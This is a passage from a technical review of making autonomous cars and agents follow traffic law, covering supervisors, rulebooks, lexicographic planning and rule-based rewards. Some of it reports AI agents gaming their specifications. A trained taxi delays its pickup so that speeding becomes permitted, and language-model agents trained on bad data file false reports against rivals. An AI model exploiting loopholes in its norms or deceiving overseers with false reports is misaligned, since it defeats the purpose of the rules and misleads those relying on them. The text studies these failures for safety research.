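This protection covers only some rules, and speeding is not one of them. In one emergency scenario, pedestrians are crossing at the end of a road with a 25 mph limit. An earlier planner, which ignored penalties, drove on without stopping. The new planner stops, but only after driving towards the pedestrians at 85 mph. The penalty for speeding stops rising at 20 mph over the limit, and the planner treats every speed above 55 mph as equally quick, so it does not favour 65 mph over 85 mph.

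Planning was also slow, taking about 4 to 5 seconds with six possible speeds and 13 to 19 seconds in harder scenarios with eleven speeds. A car at 70 mph covers more than 100 metres in 4 seconds, so this method could choose a route but not decide when to pull out.

### Supervisors for trained agents

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It has no plans that a programmer could add a rule to, which makes a separate component more attractive. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, place one between the trained agent and its actions:

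1. The agent sends the supervisor its current state and its possible actions.
2. The supervisor translates these and the norms into defeasible deontic logic, and a theorem prover works out which actions break a norm.
3. The supervisor removes those actions, and the agent picks the one with the highest expected reward from the rest.
4. If every action breaks a norm, the supervisor gives each one a score, the number of norms it complies with minus the number it violates, and picks the best.

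They tested this on a "vegan" version of the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player must not eat any ghosts, and a "vegetarian" version, in which only one type of ghost is forbidden. In the vegetarian version, the agent complied fully after they used the supervisor's log to identify and add further norms.

The scoring in step 4 would be a poor choice for a car because it counts all norms equally. The supervisor would choose one serious violation over two trivial ones if the options were otherwise the same.

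Alcaraz also points out that the supervisor considers only the next action, so it may allow one that is legal now but makes a later violation unavoidable. For example, a car might approach a green light on an icy road at the speed limit. If the light changes, the car may be unable to stop before the line, and the supervisor then has no legal action to offer.

Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, instead uses the supervisor during training to decide when to punish the agent. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, finds that existing methods for teaching agents to comply still handle only some systems of norms.

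Alcaraz's own design, the "Pinocchio" pipeline, also supervises the agent during training. Each interested party, such as a taxi company or the police, has a list of arguments about when a norm applies. Suppose a norm forbids stopping on the road, and a taxi stops there. The company's argument that taxis may stop for passengers defeats the norm, but the police's argument that there is a parking space nearby defeats the company's. The norm therefore still applies, and the agent receives a violation signal.

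The agent keeps this signal separate from its reward. It first selects the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest expected reward among them, so no amount of reward can outweigh an expected violation.

Alcaraz tested this with a simulated taxi on a 10 × 10 grid. After two million training steps, the taxi scored 77 out of a possible 79 without breaking a norm. In a variant with no penalty for delay before the pickup, it also broke no norms and achieved the best possible score, but did so by waiting until evening to collect its passenger. The passenger then counted as late, which lifted the ban on speeding. Alcaraz calls this "norm avoidance", and a supervisor that only counts violations would miss it.

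### Enforcement by other agents

The monitors in the traffic simulation are neutral, but Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied what happens when competitors report each other. They simulated groups of language-model agents that competed to market products, run chatbots or catch fish from a shared lake. Half the agents in each group were "bad": some were models trained on bad medical advice and insecure code, and others were instructed to win at all costs.

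The simplest system removed any agent that was reported. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the models trained on bad data filed many false reports, although nobody had trained them to do so. The system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, the same models' reports were mostly accurate, probably because an agent that overfishes harms all the others.

Ye and Steinhardt then tried four other systems. In one, a small language model checks each report before anyone is removed. Another also removes the reporter if the check fails. The last two give each report a weight based on the reporter's record. In the stricter of these, an agent with v valid and f false reports has a reputation of

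(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)),

where k sets the size of the penalty. With k = 3, an agent's reputation falls from 0.67 to 0.33 after one false report and to 0.17 after two. The platform checks an accusation only when the reputations of the agents making it add up to at least 0.67, so it soon ignores a habitual liar.

This system came first or second in 11 of 12 settings. On a scale where 1 is no better than chance, its worst score was 1.77. Removing false reporters outright gave the best score in several settings (up to 6.83) but also the lowest score of any system (0.72), because it punished honest mistakes as harshly as lies.

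These simulations have little in common with a motorway, but they suggest that if rival companies' cars could report each other, a regulator should not accept the reports without checking them.

### Comparing an adviser with rules in plans

| | Rules written into plans | Rules in a separate adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | One rule may be spread over goals, guards and contexts | Each entry can carry the number of the rule it came from |
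| Change of country | Rewrite the plans and repeat the model checking | Replace the set of rules, if the agent can carry out the new advice |
| Speed | No extra step | About a millisecond per query for RoTRA |
| Verification | One program to check | The agent, the rules and the terms they share all need checking |

RoTRA should be fast enough to use in a car. Collenette and colleagues measured its speed on a desktop computer, but even a much slower car computer could answer a query within the half-second reaction time used in the earlier examples.

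Adapting the agent to another country's rules can take more than replacing a file. The agent needs plans for overtaking on the left before it can follow advice based on French rules, and Collenette and colleagues have implemented only the British rules. In the Pinocchio pipeline, an operator can switch a known norm on or off, but adding a new one requires retraining because the agent consults the supervisor only during training.

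An important advantage of an adviser is that the agent's safety can be verified independently of the traffic rules. If the motorway agent used RoTRA, it would receive the advice like any other percept, and its plans would keep the guards "safe left" and "safe right". AJPF could check these guards against every possible combination of advice, so the result would hold for any set of rules, including a faulty one. Bad advice might keep the car in the wrong lane, but could not make the agent change lane unless it believed the change was safe.

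This only works if no advice, even advice labelled "must", can override the guards. Ten possible pieces of advice would also raise the number of combinations to check after each action from 128 to 131,072, so an engineer would have to limit the check to advice that affects lane changes.

### Faulty advice and ignored advice

Collenette and colleagues accept that RoTRA only moves the need for trust from the car to the adviser and the certification process. They suggest formally verifying RoTRA's program. Verification would show that the program finds the right entries, but not that the entries match the Highway Code.

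Rule 226 of the Code says that drivers "may" use fog lights when visibility is seriously reduced, but RoTRA says that they "should", so a car that follows all the advice would always turn them on in those conditions. The mistake is easy to find by comparing the two texts, and lawyers could check all 313 entries this way. If the government provided one official adviser, a single review would serve every manufacturer, but any mistake it missed would affect every car.

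The review would not cover the car's beliefs. The manufacturer would still decide when the car reports "visibility seriously reduced", and a wrong threshold would produce wrong advice even if the rules were correct.

If the car ignores RoTRA's advice, nothing happens unless somebody has added a way to enforce it. Collenette and colleagues propose two ways. An engineer could use AJPF to prove that the agent never ignores a "must", although Collenette and colleagues have not yet tried this. Such a proof would be difficult for duties such as "show consideration", which don't correspond to any particular action. Alternatively, a monitor could compare the car's behaviour with the advice while it drives, then record or report any breach, or suggest a correction.

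A supervisor like that of Neufeld and colleagues goes further by removing the forbidden action, which could also block a justified breach. Sartor and Wyner give the example of a driver who moves past a red light to make room for an emergency vehicle. For traffic norms, it is probably better to record such a breach than to block it, as long as the car stays within the safety constraints.

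## Ranking rules that conflict

A delivery van has stopped on a narrow two-way road with a solid white line down the middle, leaving 2.3 metres of its lane free. An automated car two metres wide is approaching from behind. The car can wait, pass within the lane with at most 30 centimetres between it and the van, or cross the line to leave more room.

When a stopped van partly blocks a lane beside a solid white centre line, every option open to an autonomous car behind it can conflict with some rule. Waiting holds up traffic, possibly for hours if the van has broken down. Squeezing past within the lane leaves no room for somebody to open a door. Crossing the line breaks a MUST rule in the Highway Code unless it is necessary for passing a stationary vehicle and the road is clear. The Highway Code gives no figure for how narrow the gap must be before crossing is necessary.

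A rigid agent never crosses a no-passing line. Manas and colleagues describe a planner that looks up the local traffic rules and disables overtaking when it detects a no-passing zone. If a stopped van filled the lane, a planner like this would wait until the van left, unless someone had programmed an exception. A programmer could add exceptions for stationary vehicles, fallen branches and so on, but 12 rules form 66 pairs that might conflict, and 200 rules form 19,900. Ranking the rules deals with all the pairs at once, including those for which nobody has written an exception.

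### Rulebooks

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe the ranking method they used at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. Each rule is a function that scores a whole trajectory, including the movements of other road users. A score of 0 means full compliance, and higher scores mean worse violations.

The choice of score matters most when the car has to break the rule. If a speed limit rule gives a score of 1 for any speeding, a car that must exceed the limit briefly has no reason to slow down again. Censi and colleagues instead suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a crash still brakes.

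A rulebook is a finite set of these rules with a priority order. The order can be partial, which means that some pairs of rules have no ranking between them. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

In words, wherever x does worse than y, it has to do better on something more important.

One of their examples is very close to the case of the van. The table gives simplified scores for four trajectories:

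| Trajectory | Blocked | Leaves its lane | Too close to the obstacle | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stops behind the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| b: squeezes past in its lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Longer than a |
| c: crosses the lane boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longer than b |
| d: crosses it on a wider path | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

Suppose avoiding a blockage ranks highest and a short path ranks lowest, with lane keeping and clearance in between but not ranked against each other. Every way of passing then beats stopping, and c beats d because its path is shorter. The rulebook doesn't rank b against c. The car squeezes past (b) if lane keeping ranks above clearance, and crosses the boundary (c) if clearance ranks higher. Censi and colleagues got these two results when they ran the planner for their research car with each order.

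They leave such gaps on purpose. They want regulators to set the priorities that matter to the public and manufacturers to settle the rest.

A rulebook also always gives the agent an action, because Censi and colleagues don't classify any option as infeasible. If every trajectory is bad, the car takes the least bad one.

### Extending a rulebook

Censi and colleagues allow three operations on an existing rulebook:

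- Priority refinement ranks two rules that had no order between them.
- Aggregation merges rules of equal rank into a single score, for example by adding them with positive weights.
- Augmentation adds a new rule below all the others.

Each operation provably preserves every strict preference. If x was better than y before, it still is afterwards, though a tie may turn into a preference. For augmentation, this is because x must score better than y on at least one of the old rules. That rule outranks the new one, so the new score can't overturn the preference.

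The theorem covers a new rule only if it is added at the bottom of the ranking. Censi and colleagues show that a rule added at the top can reverse any existing preference, and that one added in the middle can reverse preferences that depended on the rules below it. If a new rule isn't ranked relative to an existing one, two trajectories can become incomparable even though one used to be better.

This restriction is serious because most new traffic rules belong in the middle of the ranking. The 2021 advice to give room to people stopped on the hard shoulder has to outrank "keep left", or it would never change what the car does. Censi and colleagues also propose an international rulebook to which each country adds its own rules, such as which side of the road to use. If driving on the correct side were a new rule, the theorem would cover it only if it ranked below passenger comfort. An engineer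 who adds a rule in the middle therefore has to recheck any behaviour that depends on the rules below it.

### Choosing the least bad trajectory

Minimum-violation planning uses such a ranking to choose a trajectory when the car can't satisfy every rule:

1. Generate possible trajectories for the car.
2. Predict how other road users will move.
3. Score each trajectory on every rule.
4. Keep the trajectories with the lowest score on the highest-ranked rule.
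5. Among those, keep the ones with the lowest score on the next rule, and continue down the list.

Steps 4 and 5 are lexicographic optimisation, which works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. If X₀ is the set of all the options, each later set is

Xᵢ = {x in Xᵢ₋₁ : rᵢ(x) is as low as possible}.

Wongpiromsarn (2026) notes in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* that when a complete ranking is needed, an engineer can always complete a partial one without contradicting any of its preferences. The best option under the complete ranking is then also optimal under the partial one.

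With this method, adding a norm below a safety rule can't make the safety score worse. Let r₁ be the safety score and r₂ the new norm:

1. Without the norm, the planner chooses from X₁, the options with the lowest r₁.
2. With the norm, it chooses from X₂, which is part of X₁, so r₁ is still as low as possible.

The same argument works if several rules rank above the norm. The ranking alone doesn't rule out a collision, because the lowest possible score may still be above 0. To connect the ranking with the motorway proof, the engineer would have to define r₁ so that it is 0 only for actions inside the verified control envelope, and make sure the options always include one of those actions. The planner would then always choose from the envelope, and the proof by refinement would apply.

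### Why a weighted sum is different

Many planners instead multiply each violation by a weight and add up the results. Suppose the weights are 3 for safety and 1 for a norm:

| Option | Safety violation | Norm violation | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The weighted sum selects option 2, which is unsafe, even though safety has three times the weight. Lexicographic choice selects option 1. Raising the safety weight to 6 would fix this example, but the sum would fail again if option 1 had a norm violation of 7. No fixed weight prevents this if norm violations can grow without limit or safety violations can be arbitrarily small.

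Engineers still use weights because they make planning fast. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner from TORC Robotics that puts its rules into four tiers (safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency) whose weights differ by orders of magnitude. It replans ten times a second, with a median computing time of 28 milliseconds.

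The weights only bias the planner towards the higher tiers, so a large enough gain in a lower tier can outweigh a safety violation. Even collision avoidance is a penalty rather than a fixed limit. The planner also squares each violation, which makes the penalty for small ones very low. With weights of 1,000 for safety and 1 for norms, for example, a safety violation of 0.01 would add a penalty of 0.1, while a norm violation of 1 would add a penalty of 1.

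Hajieghrary and colleagues tested the planner in simulation on 150 recorded traffic scenarios. Its average compliance across 16 safety and regulatory rules was only 0.04 percentage points lower than the human driver's. But its compliance with the speed limit was 2.3 points lower, and its compliance with the rule against driving on non-traversable surfaces was 2.9 points lower, mainly in scenarios where the planner's path differed most from the human's.

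### Packing the ranking into one number

Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, found a way to use a weighted sum without losing the ranking. Their main example is also a broken-down vehicle in the car's lane. They rank avoiding collisions first, making progress second and staying in the lane third, and write each rule in signal temporal logic (STL).

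The method has four steps:

1. Score each violation. The usual STL score doesn't depend on how long a car stays out of its lane, so Halder and colleagues use one that also includes the duration.
2. Round each score to a whole number. Without rounding, a difference of 0.001 on one rule would make everything below it irrelevant. Full compliance always gets 0, and any violation gets at least 1.
3. Combine the whole numbers into one. Collisions have two levels (0 and 1), progress has seven and lane keeping has four, so they need one, three and two binary digits. Placing these digits side by side gives 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane.
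4. Search for the trajectory with the lowest number. In the traffic tests, the program began with 1,000 random variations of steering and acceleration, simulated them, and shifted its plan towards the best. It did this 20 times, with smaller variations and fewer samples each time, and returned the best trajectory it had found.

For the broken-down vehicle, the numbers are:

| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane | Combined |
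|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes but fails to return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Gets furthest but fails to return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in its lane behind the vehicle | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Hits the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

Halder and colleagues prove that comparing the combined numbers always gives the same result as comparing the rounded scores in order of rank. This works because the lower-ranked scores have a maximum. Progress and lane keeping together add at most 27, which is less than the 32 for a collision. In the earlier example, the number of norm violations ranges from 0 to 5 and needs three binary digits, so the safety weight becomes 8. Option 1 then scores 5 and option 2 scores 8, so the agent picks option 1, the safe one.

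They tested the method with 12 rules on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. The method took 0.38 seconds on average to find a trajectory. Optimising one rule at a time took 4.9 seconds and found no solution in 51.3% of scenarios. When both methods found a solution, the quality was nearly identical. The rule-by-rule method failed so often partly because their implementation discards every random sample that does worse on a higher-ranked rule, so it can run out of samples.

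In a longer simulation at a busy junction, the car moved right to let an ambulance pass, returned to its lane, and braked hard when an impatient driver cut in. The planner was meant to update every 0.2 seconds but took 0.38 seconds on a workstation processor, so it is still too slow to keep that schedule in a real car.

### Approximate answers and short horizons

The two-line proof assumes that the planner finds the exact optimum, but random sampling may not find it. Halder and colleagues compared their search program with five others, and the best of those found a better trajectory than theirs in about a quarter of the scenarios. If adding a norm changes the search, the car might miss a safer trajectory that it would otherwise have found.

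Rounding weakens the result too. If two trajectories violate the safe gap by 1.1 and 1.9 metres and both round to the same level, the agent may choose the worse one because it does better on a lower-ranked norm. A lower-ranked norm can't make the agent choose either trajectory over one that keeps a safe gap throughout, because only full compliance gets level 0. Halder and colleagues found that finer levels reduce the extra violation that rounding causes.

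Wongpiromsarn's algorithm measures how far its answer could be from the best. It divides the possible plans into boxes, calculates the highest and lowest possible risk in each, and discards boxes that can't contain the best plan. If it has to stop early, it reports the largest possible shortfall for each rule. A lower-ranked rule could then worsen the top safety score by at most the shortfall reported for that score. However, the engineer has to know how fast each risk can change from one plan to another.

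Halder et al. and Hajieghrary et al. both plan only three seconds ahead. Suppose the car pulls out around the van at 30 mph while another car approaches at 60 mph from 150 metres away. They would meet in 3.7 seconds, so a three-second prediction would not include the collision. The planner would detect the danger less than a second later, but by then the car might be beside the van with no room to move back.

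Other drivers react to the car and have their own priorities. *Approximate solutions to games of ordered preference* (2025) proposes an algorithm that ranks the car's preferences while accounting for those of other drivers. The computation required has so far limited the use of such rankings in real-time systems.

### Scores that miss the risk

The ranking can only prioritize what the scores measure. Halder and colleagues' 12-rule test scores a collision as yes or no, so when a crash is unavoidable, the collision rule doesn't favor a slower one.

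A planner also has to score a trajectory before it knows what other people will do. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, illustrates the problem with a car doing 15 m/s towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Slowing down makes them more likely to step out, because they may think the car is giving way. The collision score is the square of the impact speed, and the probabilities are invented:

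| Option | Chance that somebody steps out | Expected score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same speed | 0.1% | 0.225 | 225 |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 1.75 | 175 |
| Brake to a stop | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the same speed but move over by 1 metre | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

Of the first two options, keeping the same speed has the better expected score, but slowing down is better in the worst case. If the designer accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision, keeping the same speed is the best of all four options because it breaks no other rule. If the limit is stricter, the car stops or moves over, depending on how far it is allowed to leave its lane.

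Accepting some risk lets the rules ranked below safety affect the agent's choices, which they would rarely do if every tiny difference in collision risk counted. But it also means that following a norm can raise the actual risk up to the accepted level, because the safety score stays at 0 until the risk exceeds that level.

Moving over seems safe in the example only because there is no oncoming traffic. An incident in Romania prompted the example. A Tesla there hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen into the road.

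### Disagreements about the order

Censi and colleagues think that human safety clearly belongs at the top but that every other priority is open to debate. They estimate that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups. Their software had about 15 rules at the time.

The order of the rules can change how severe a crash is. In one experiment, a car is travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and it can't stop in time. If all collisions rank equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more distance to brake and hits the other vehicle at a lower speed. If avoiding collisions that are its own fault takes priority, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle coming the wrong way at a higher speed. That second ranking reduces the company's liability but makes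 the crash worse, which is a good reason not to let the company choose the order.

Halder and colleagues rank the rules in two different orders. In their example of the broken-down vehicle, progress ranks above lane keeping, so the car passes. In their 12-rule test, lane keeping ranks sixth and keeping to the schedule ranks last. If a van filled the lane, an exact planner using that second order would probably wait behind it indefinitely, like the rigid agent.

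The right order can also depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios for automated driving, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, which may need to rank progress above lane rules. It offers its own orders only as reference points and proposes tuning them with data. But data on people's preferences may not settle the order. Wongpiromsarn cites earlier findings that people disagree about the best way to drive.

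### Exceptions that nobody has listed

Even an agreed order of specific rules would be incomplete, because traffic law leaves some exceptions open. Dutch law, for example, does this even though it explicitly ranks many of its written rules. An engineer can encode that ranking, in which traffic signs override general rules, temporary signs override permanent ones, and a police officer's instructions override both.

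Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act forbids any behaviour that endangers or obstructs traffic, or could do so, which gives every specific rule an unwritten exception when following it would be dangerous. Dutch law also allows a driver to break a rule when this is necessary to protect a legitimate interest, for example by carefully passing a red light to get an injured person to hospital. Nobody can list all these situations in advance, and defeasible logic can only apply exceptions that somebody has written down.

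Always choosing the most cautious action doesn't solve the problem either. Police in California stopped a Google car that was holding up a queue of traffic by driving at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone. Google had limited the car to 25 mph for safety.

Designers have several possible replies:

- They can add the general duties to the rulebook, with a high-ranked score for danger and a lower one for obstruction. The car could then cross the line to avoid a fallen branch even if nobody had thought of branches. But somebody still has to define danger as a number, and the score will miss any danger that its definition leaves out.
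- They can replace a vague term with a cautious working definition. The car doesn't need the full legal meaning of "clear" to pass the van. It could cross the line only if it can see far enough to return before any oncoming car arrives. It would sometimes wait when a human driver could lawfully go, and government and industry would have to agree on how much waiting is acceptable.
- They can make the car avoid difficult choices. Dutch courts pay more attention to whether a driver took enough care beforehand than to how the driver resolved a dilemma. A car that slows down early and stops well behind the van can see more of the road before it decides.
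- They can require approval for deliberate violations. In the design by Halder and colleagues, a safety operator or an automated checker should approve each one, and if approval is refused, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. A human operator has time to do this for a car waiting behind a van, but not for one that has to swerve within a second.

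## Trained drivers: rules in the reward and compliance measured afterwards

A planner with ranked rules has a list that an engineer can read, but many newer driving systems have no such list because they use a neural network that learned to drive from examples. The network turns camera images into steering and throttle commands using millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training.

The method used on the motorway agent doesn't work for such a network. AJPF could try every combination of the lane-changing agent's percepts because there were only 128, but even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions. The property that AJPF checked also refers to a belief, "safe right", which the program stores under that name. A network has no such entry and no plans with guards, so the property has nothing to refer to.

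An engineer can still put a monitor derived from a proof, or a supervisor that removes forbidden actions, between the network and the controls. Without either, the network has to learn the rules in training, and the engineer has to test the car to find out how well it obeys them.

### Highway Code rules as a reward

*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) tries this with the Highway Code. The researchers, from the University of Surrey and George Washington University, trained a model with about two billion parameters. It takes one image from a front camera, a text description of the car's speed and other measurements, and an instruction such as "turn left". It outputs throttle, steering and a written explanation.

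The model first learned by imitation, from about 20,000 images recorded in the driving simulator CARLA. The "expert" it imitated was a hand-written program that followed a route and reacted to red lights and obstacles ahead. The rules came in at the next stage, which used reinforcement learning. For each image:

1. A separate vision-language model, which the training leaves unchanged, reads the image and fills in a list of true-or-false facts, such as whether the road is wet.
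2. A logic program called PyReason works out from these facts which rules apply and how strict their thresholds are.
3. The driving model predicts an action, and the training program samples four variations of it.
4. A simple model of the car's motion predicts the result of each variation a moment later.
5. Each rule scores each variation: +1 if the variation satisfies it, −1 if it violates it and 0 if the rule doesn't apply.
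6. The training program turns the scores into a reward and makes the better variations more likely in future.

The three encoded rules are short:

| Highway Code | Encoded check |
|---|---|
| Rule 125, safe speed | Speed is no higher than the lowest of four limits, for road layout, other road users, weather and visibility |
| Rule 126, following distance | The gap is at least a base stopping distance, multiplied by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, road and vehicle |
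| Rule H, hierarchy of road users | The car starts to slow down when it has to give way, for example to pedestrians at a zebra crossing |

These definitions include several choices that the Code does not specify. If the road is wet and visibility is poor, only the larger factor affects the gap. The gap formula also omits the speed of the car in front, which the collision proof for the motorway agent depends on.

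The reward for an action a, where the expert's action was a\*, is

R = (1/n) Σ s_r + 0.05 (p/n) − ‖a − a\*‖².

Here n is the number of rules that apply, s_r is the score on rule r, and p is the number of rules satisfied. The last term penalizes departures from the expert and equals the squared difference in throttle plus the squared difference in steering.

When all three rules apply, an action that satisfies them all earns 1.05 before the penalty, and one that breaks a single rule earns about 0.37, which is 0.68 less. If the expert was at full throttle and the rule calls for no throttle, obeying the rule incurs a penalty of 1, so the agent earns more by copying the expert and breaking the rule. This is the weakness of weighted sums again. The rules also count equally, so following too closely lowers the reward as much as failing to give way to a pedestrian.

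### Results on held-out images

Dagda and colleagues tested three versions of the training method, which differ mainly in how they compare the four variations. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each variation's reward. GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, and GDPO treats the rule and imitation parts of the reward separately. The test used about 3,600 simulated images that the model had not seen in training. Each rule's score runs from −1 (always violated when it applies) to +1 (always satisfied).

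| | Imitation only | GRPO | GDPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall pass rate | 92.9% | 97.3% | 97.4% | 97.6% |
| Safe speed | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Following distance | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Hierarchy of road users | −1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The first column shows that a high average can hide a failure on one check. After imitation alone, the model never slowed down when it had to give way, but it still passed 92.9% of the checks overall because the others were mostly easy to pass.

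Compliance with the following-distance rule barely improved. A score of 0.80 means the car kept the required gap in about 90% of the images where the rule applied, compared with 87% before. During training, the violation rate kept moving between 8% and 16%. Dagda and colleagues think this rule is harder because the gap also depends on the car in front, the traffic lights and the road surface. It is also the rule closest to the motorway agent's safety constraint, which that agent's controller is proved to satisfy in every run of the model.

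On roads labelled icy, the imitating model kept to a safe speed 43.6% of the time, and all three versions raised this to 100%. The reported explanation for the low figure is that the expert itself drove too fast on ice. But the recordings cover clear and rainy weather, and the vision-language model assigned the labels, so some of the "icy" roads may have been wet.

It is also unclear how much of the overall gain comes from the rules. The second stage rewarded imitation too, and ran for 15 passes through the data, compared with four in the first. The average throttle error fell from 47% to 19%, so the model was still learning to copy the expert. A run with the imitation penalty and no rules would have separated the two effects, but the study doesn't include one.

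It does include runs that leave out one rule at a time. Without the hierarchy rule in the reward, violations of that rule rose from 0 to 6.1%. Dagda and colleagues conclude that each rule mainly teaches the behaviour it describes. However, violations of the hierarchy rule also rose to 5.4% without the speed rule and to 4.4% without the distance rule, although the hierarchy rule was still in the reward. So giving way seems to have depended on all three rules, perhaps because they all reward slowing down.

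On straight roads, the best version braked in 38.7% of cases and accelerated in 4%, compared with about 30% and 10% for the other two. The reward has no term for reaching the destination, so only the imitation penalty discourages the car from driving very slowly.

### What an offline pass rate leaves out

In the test, the model predicted the next five steps from recorded images, and a program checked the predictions. The model never drove, so its predictions didn't affect the images it received. On a road, each action changes what the camera sees next. A car that drifts slightly too close to a lorry may face a situation missing from the expert's recordings, and its next action may be worse. Other drivers also react to the car. Dagda and colleagues plan to let the model drive in the simulator, which would test how it handles these effects.

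The pass rate also depends on the facts supplied to the rules. If the vision-language model misses a pedestrian at a crossing, the hierarchy rule doesn't apply and the car can't fail it. The same model supplied the facts in both training and testing, so the test can't reveal its mistakes. CARLA records exactly where everything is, so checking the facts against that record would have shown how often they were wrong.

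A perfect score on a small sample does not rule out failures. Even if each of the 3,600 images had been a separate occasion to give way, zero violations would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 1 in 1,200. At that rate, a car that has to give way 50 times a day would fail about once every 24 days. The uncertainty is larger than this suggests, because the rule applied in only some of the images and neighbouring images are alike.

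"Keep left unless overtaking" would be hard to add to this reward. The program evaluates one forward-facing image and a short prediction, which don't show how long the car has been in the middle lane or whether there is room behind it on the left. It would need a record of recent driving and a view to the side and rear.

### Twenty systems in a Chinese competition

Monitoring real cars avoids some of these problems. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses a language model to derive its rules from the text of Chinese traffic law, and applies it to 20 automated driving systems from research institutions.

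They first split four national laws and one national standard into 310 provisions, each covering one kind of situation. They also drew up a tree of 227 tags for traffic situations, such as "T-intersection" under "Intersection" under "Road". A language model with about eight billion parameters identifies which tags each provision depends on. To help with this, they trained a sequence of 20 artificial words for every tag, which the model takes as input along with the legal text.

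A provision then applies if all its tags are present in the current situation. RoTRA, the adviser for the British Highway Code, selects its rules in the same way. Finally, the language model sorts the applicable provisions into things the car must do and must not do.

Jian and colleagues tested both steps against answers written by people. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| Task | Best earlier method | New method |
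|---|---|---|
| Matching provisions to situations | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Deriving what the car must do | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Deriving what the car must not do | 0.39 | 0.77 |

The last two rows show how many words the derived requirement shares with the correct one, across 896 tag combinations. Shared words are a rough guide to legal accuracy, because a requirement can match nearly every word and still omit an exception. A score of 0.77 would be too low for a monitor that issued fines without human review.

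For the field test, the cars drove on real roads while a computer added virtual traffic around them. The monitor was in the boot and received the paths of the car and the virtual vehicles. The 15 scenarios were based on situations where human drivers often break the law and were designed to provoke violations. Experts confirmed the results.

More than half of the systems failed to give way properly to those with priority, such as emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic at junctions without lights, and pedestrians at marked crossings. Seventeen of the 20 (85%) made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings. They crossed double yellow lines, changed lane across solid white lines, or kept driving astride a broken line.

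Because the scenarios were meant to provoke violations, these figures are a poor guide to how often the cars would break the law on an ordinary journey. They do show that systems from many independent teams share the same weaknesses. Jian and colleagues suspect that many systems represent other road users only as objects to avoid, with no record of who has priority. That would explain the shared weaknesses, but it is inferred from the systems' behaviour. The study also doesn't report which of the 20 systems were trained and which relied on hand-written rules, so it can't show that training was the cause.

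### Searching for violations automatically

People designed those 15 scenarios by hand, but a program can search for such scenarios if it has the law as a formula. According to *MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026), the 2022 tool LawBreaker combined a formal specification of traffic law with fuzz testing, which means running software on many varied inputs to make it fail.

A search of this kind works best with a formula that gives a score. Suppose the rule is that a car must return to the left lane within ten seconds of having room to do so, and the score is the number of seconds left over:

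1. The tool runs the car's software in a simulator. The car passes a lorry and returns after 4 seconds, for a score of 6.
2. It varies the scene, for example by changing the traffic ahead. In one variation the car returns after 9 seconds, for a score of 1.
3. It keeps that variation, because it is closest to a violation, and makes further changes to it.
4. In a later variation the car takes 11 seconds. The score is −1, and the tool saves the scene as a violation that engineers can replay.

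Without the score, the tool would have to search without guidance, because its only information would be that the first three steps had produced no violation. The method doesn't need the car's source code, so it works for a neural network as well as for a program with plans. Unlike model checking, it can't show that no violation exists. If it finds nothing after a million runs, the car may obey the rules, or the tool may have searched in the wrong places. Any mistake in the formula, such as the one that lets a car drive past a Stop sign into a safe gap, also carries over to the results.

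Software also has to evaluate the rule quickly in each scene, for each action the car might take. Labzhaniia and colleagues built a checker called MakSafe for this, and a test generator could use a similar one. MakSafe represents a road as connected lanes and calculates the stretch of lane each vehicle will cover. Whenever the car has a choice of lane, MakSafe starts a new branch of the prediction, and it checks the rule separately on each branch.

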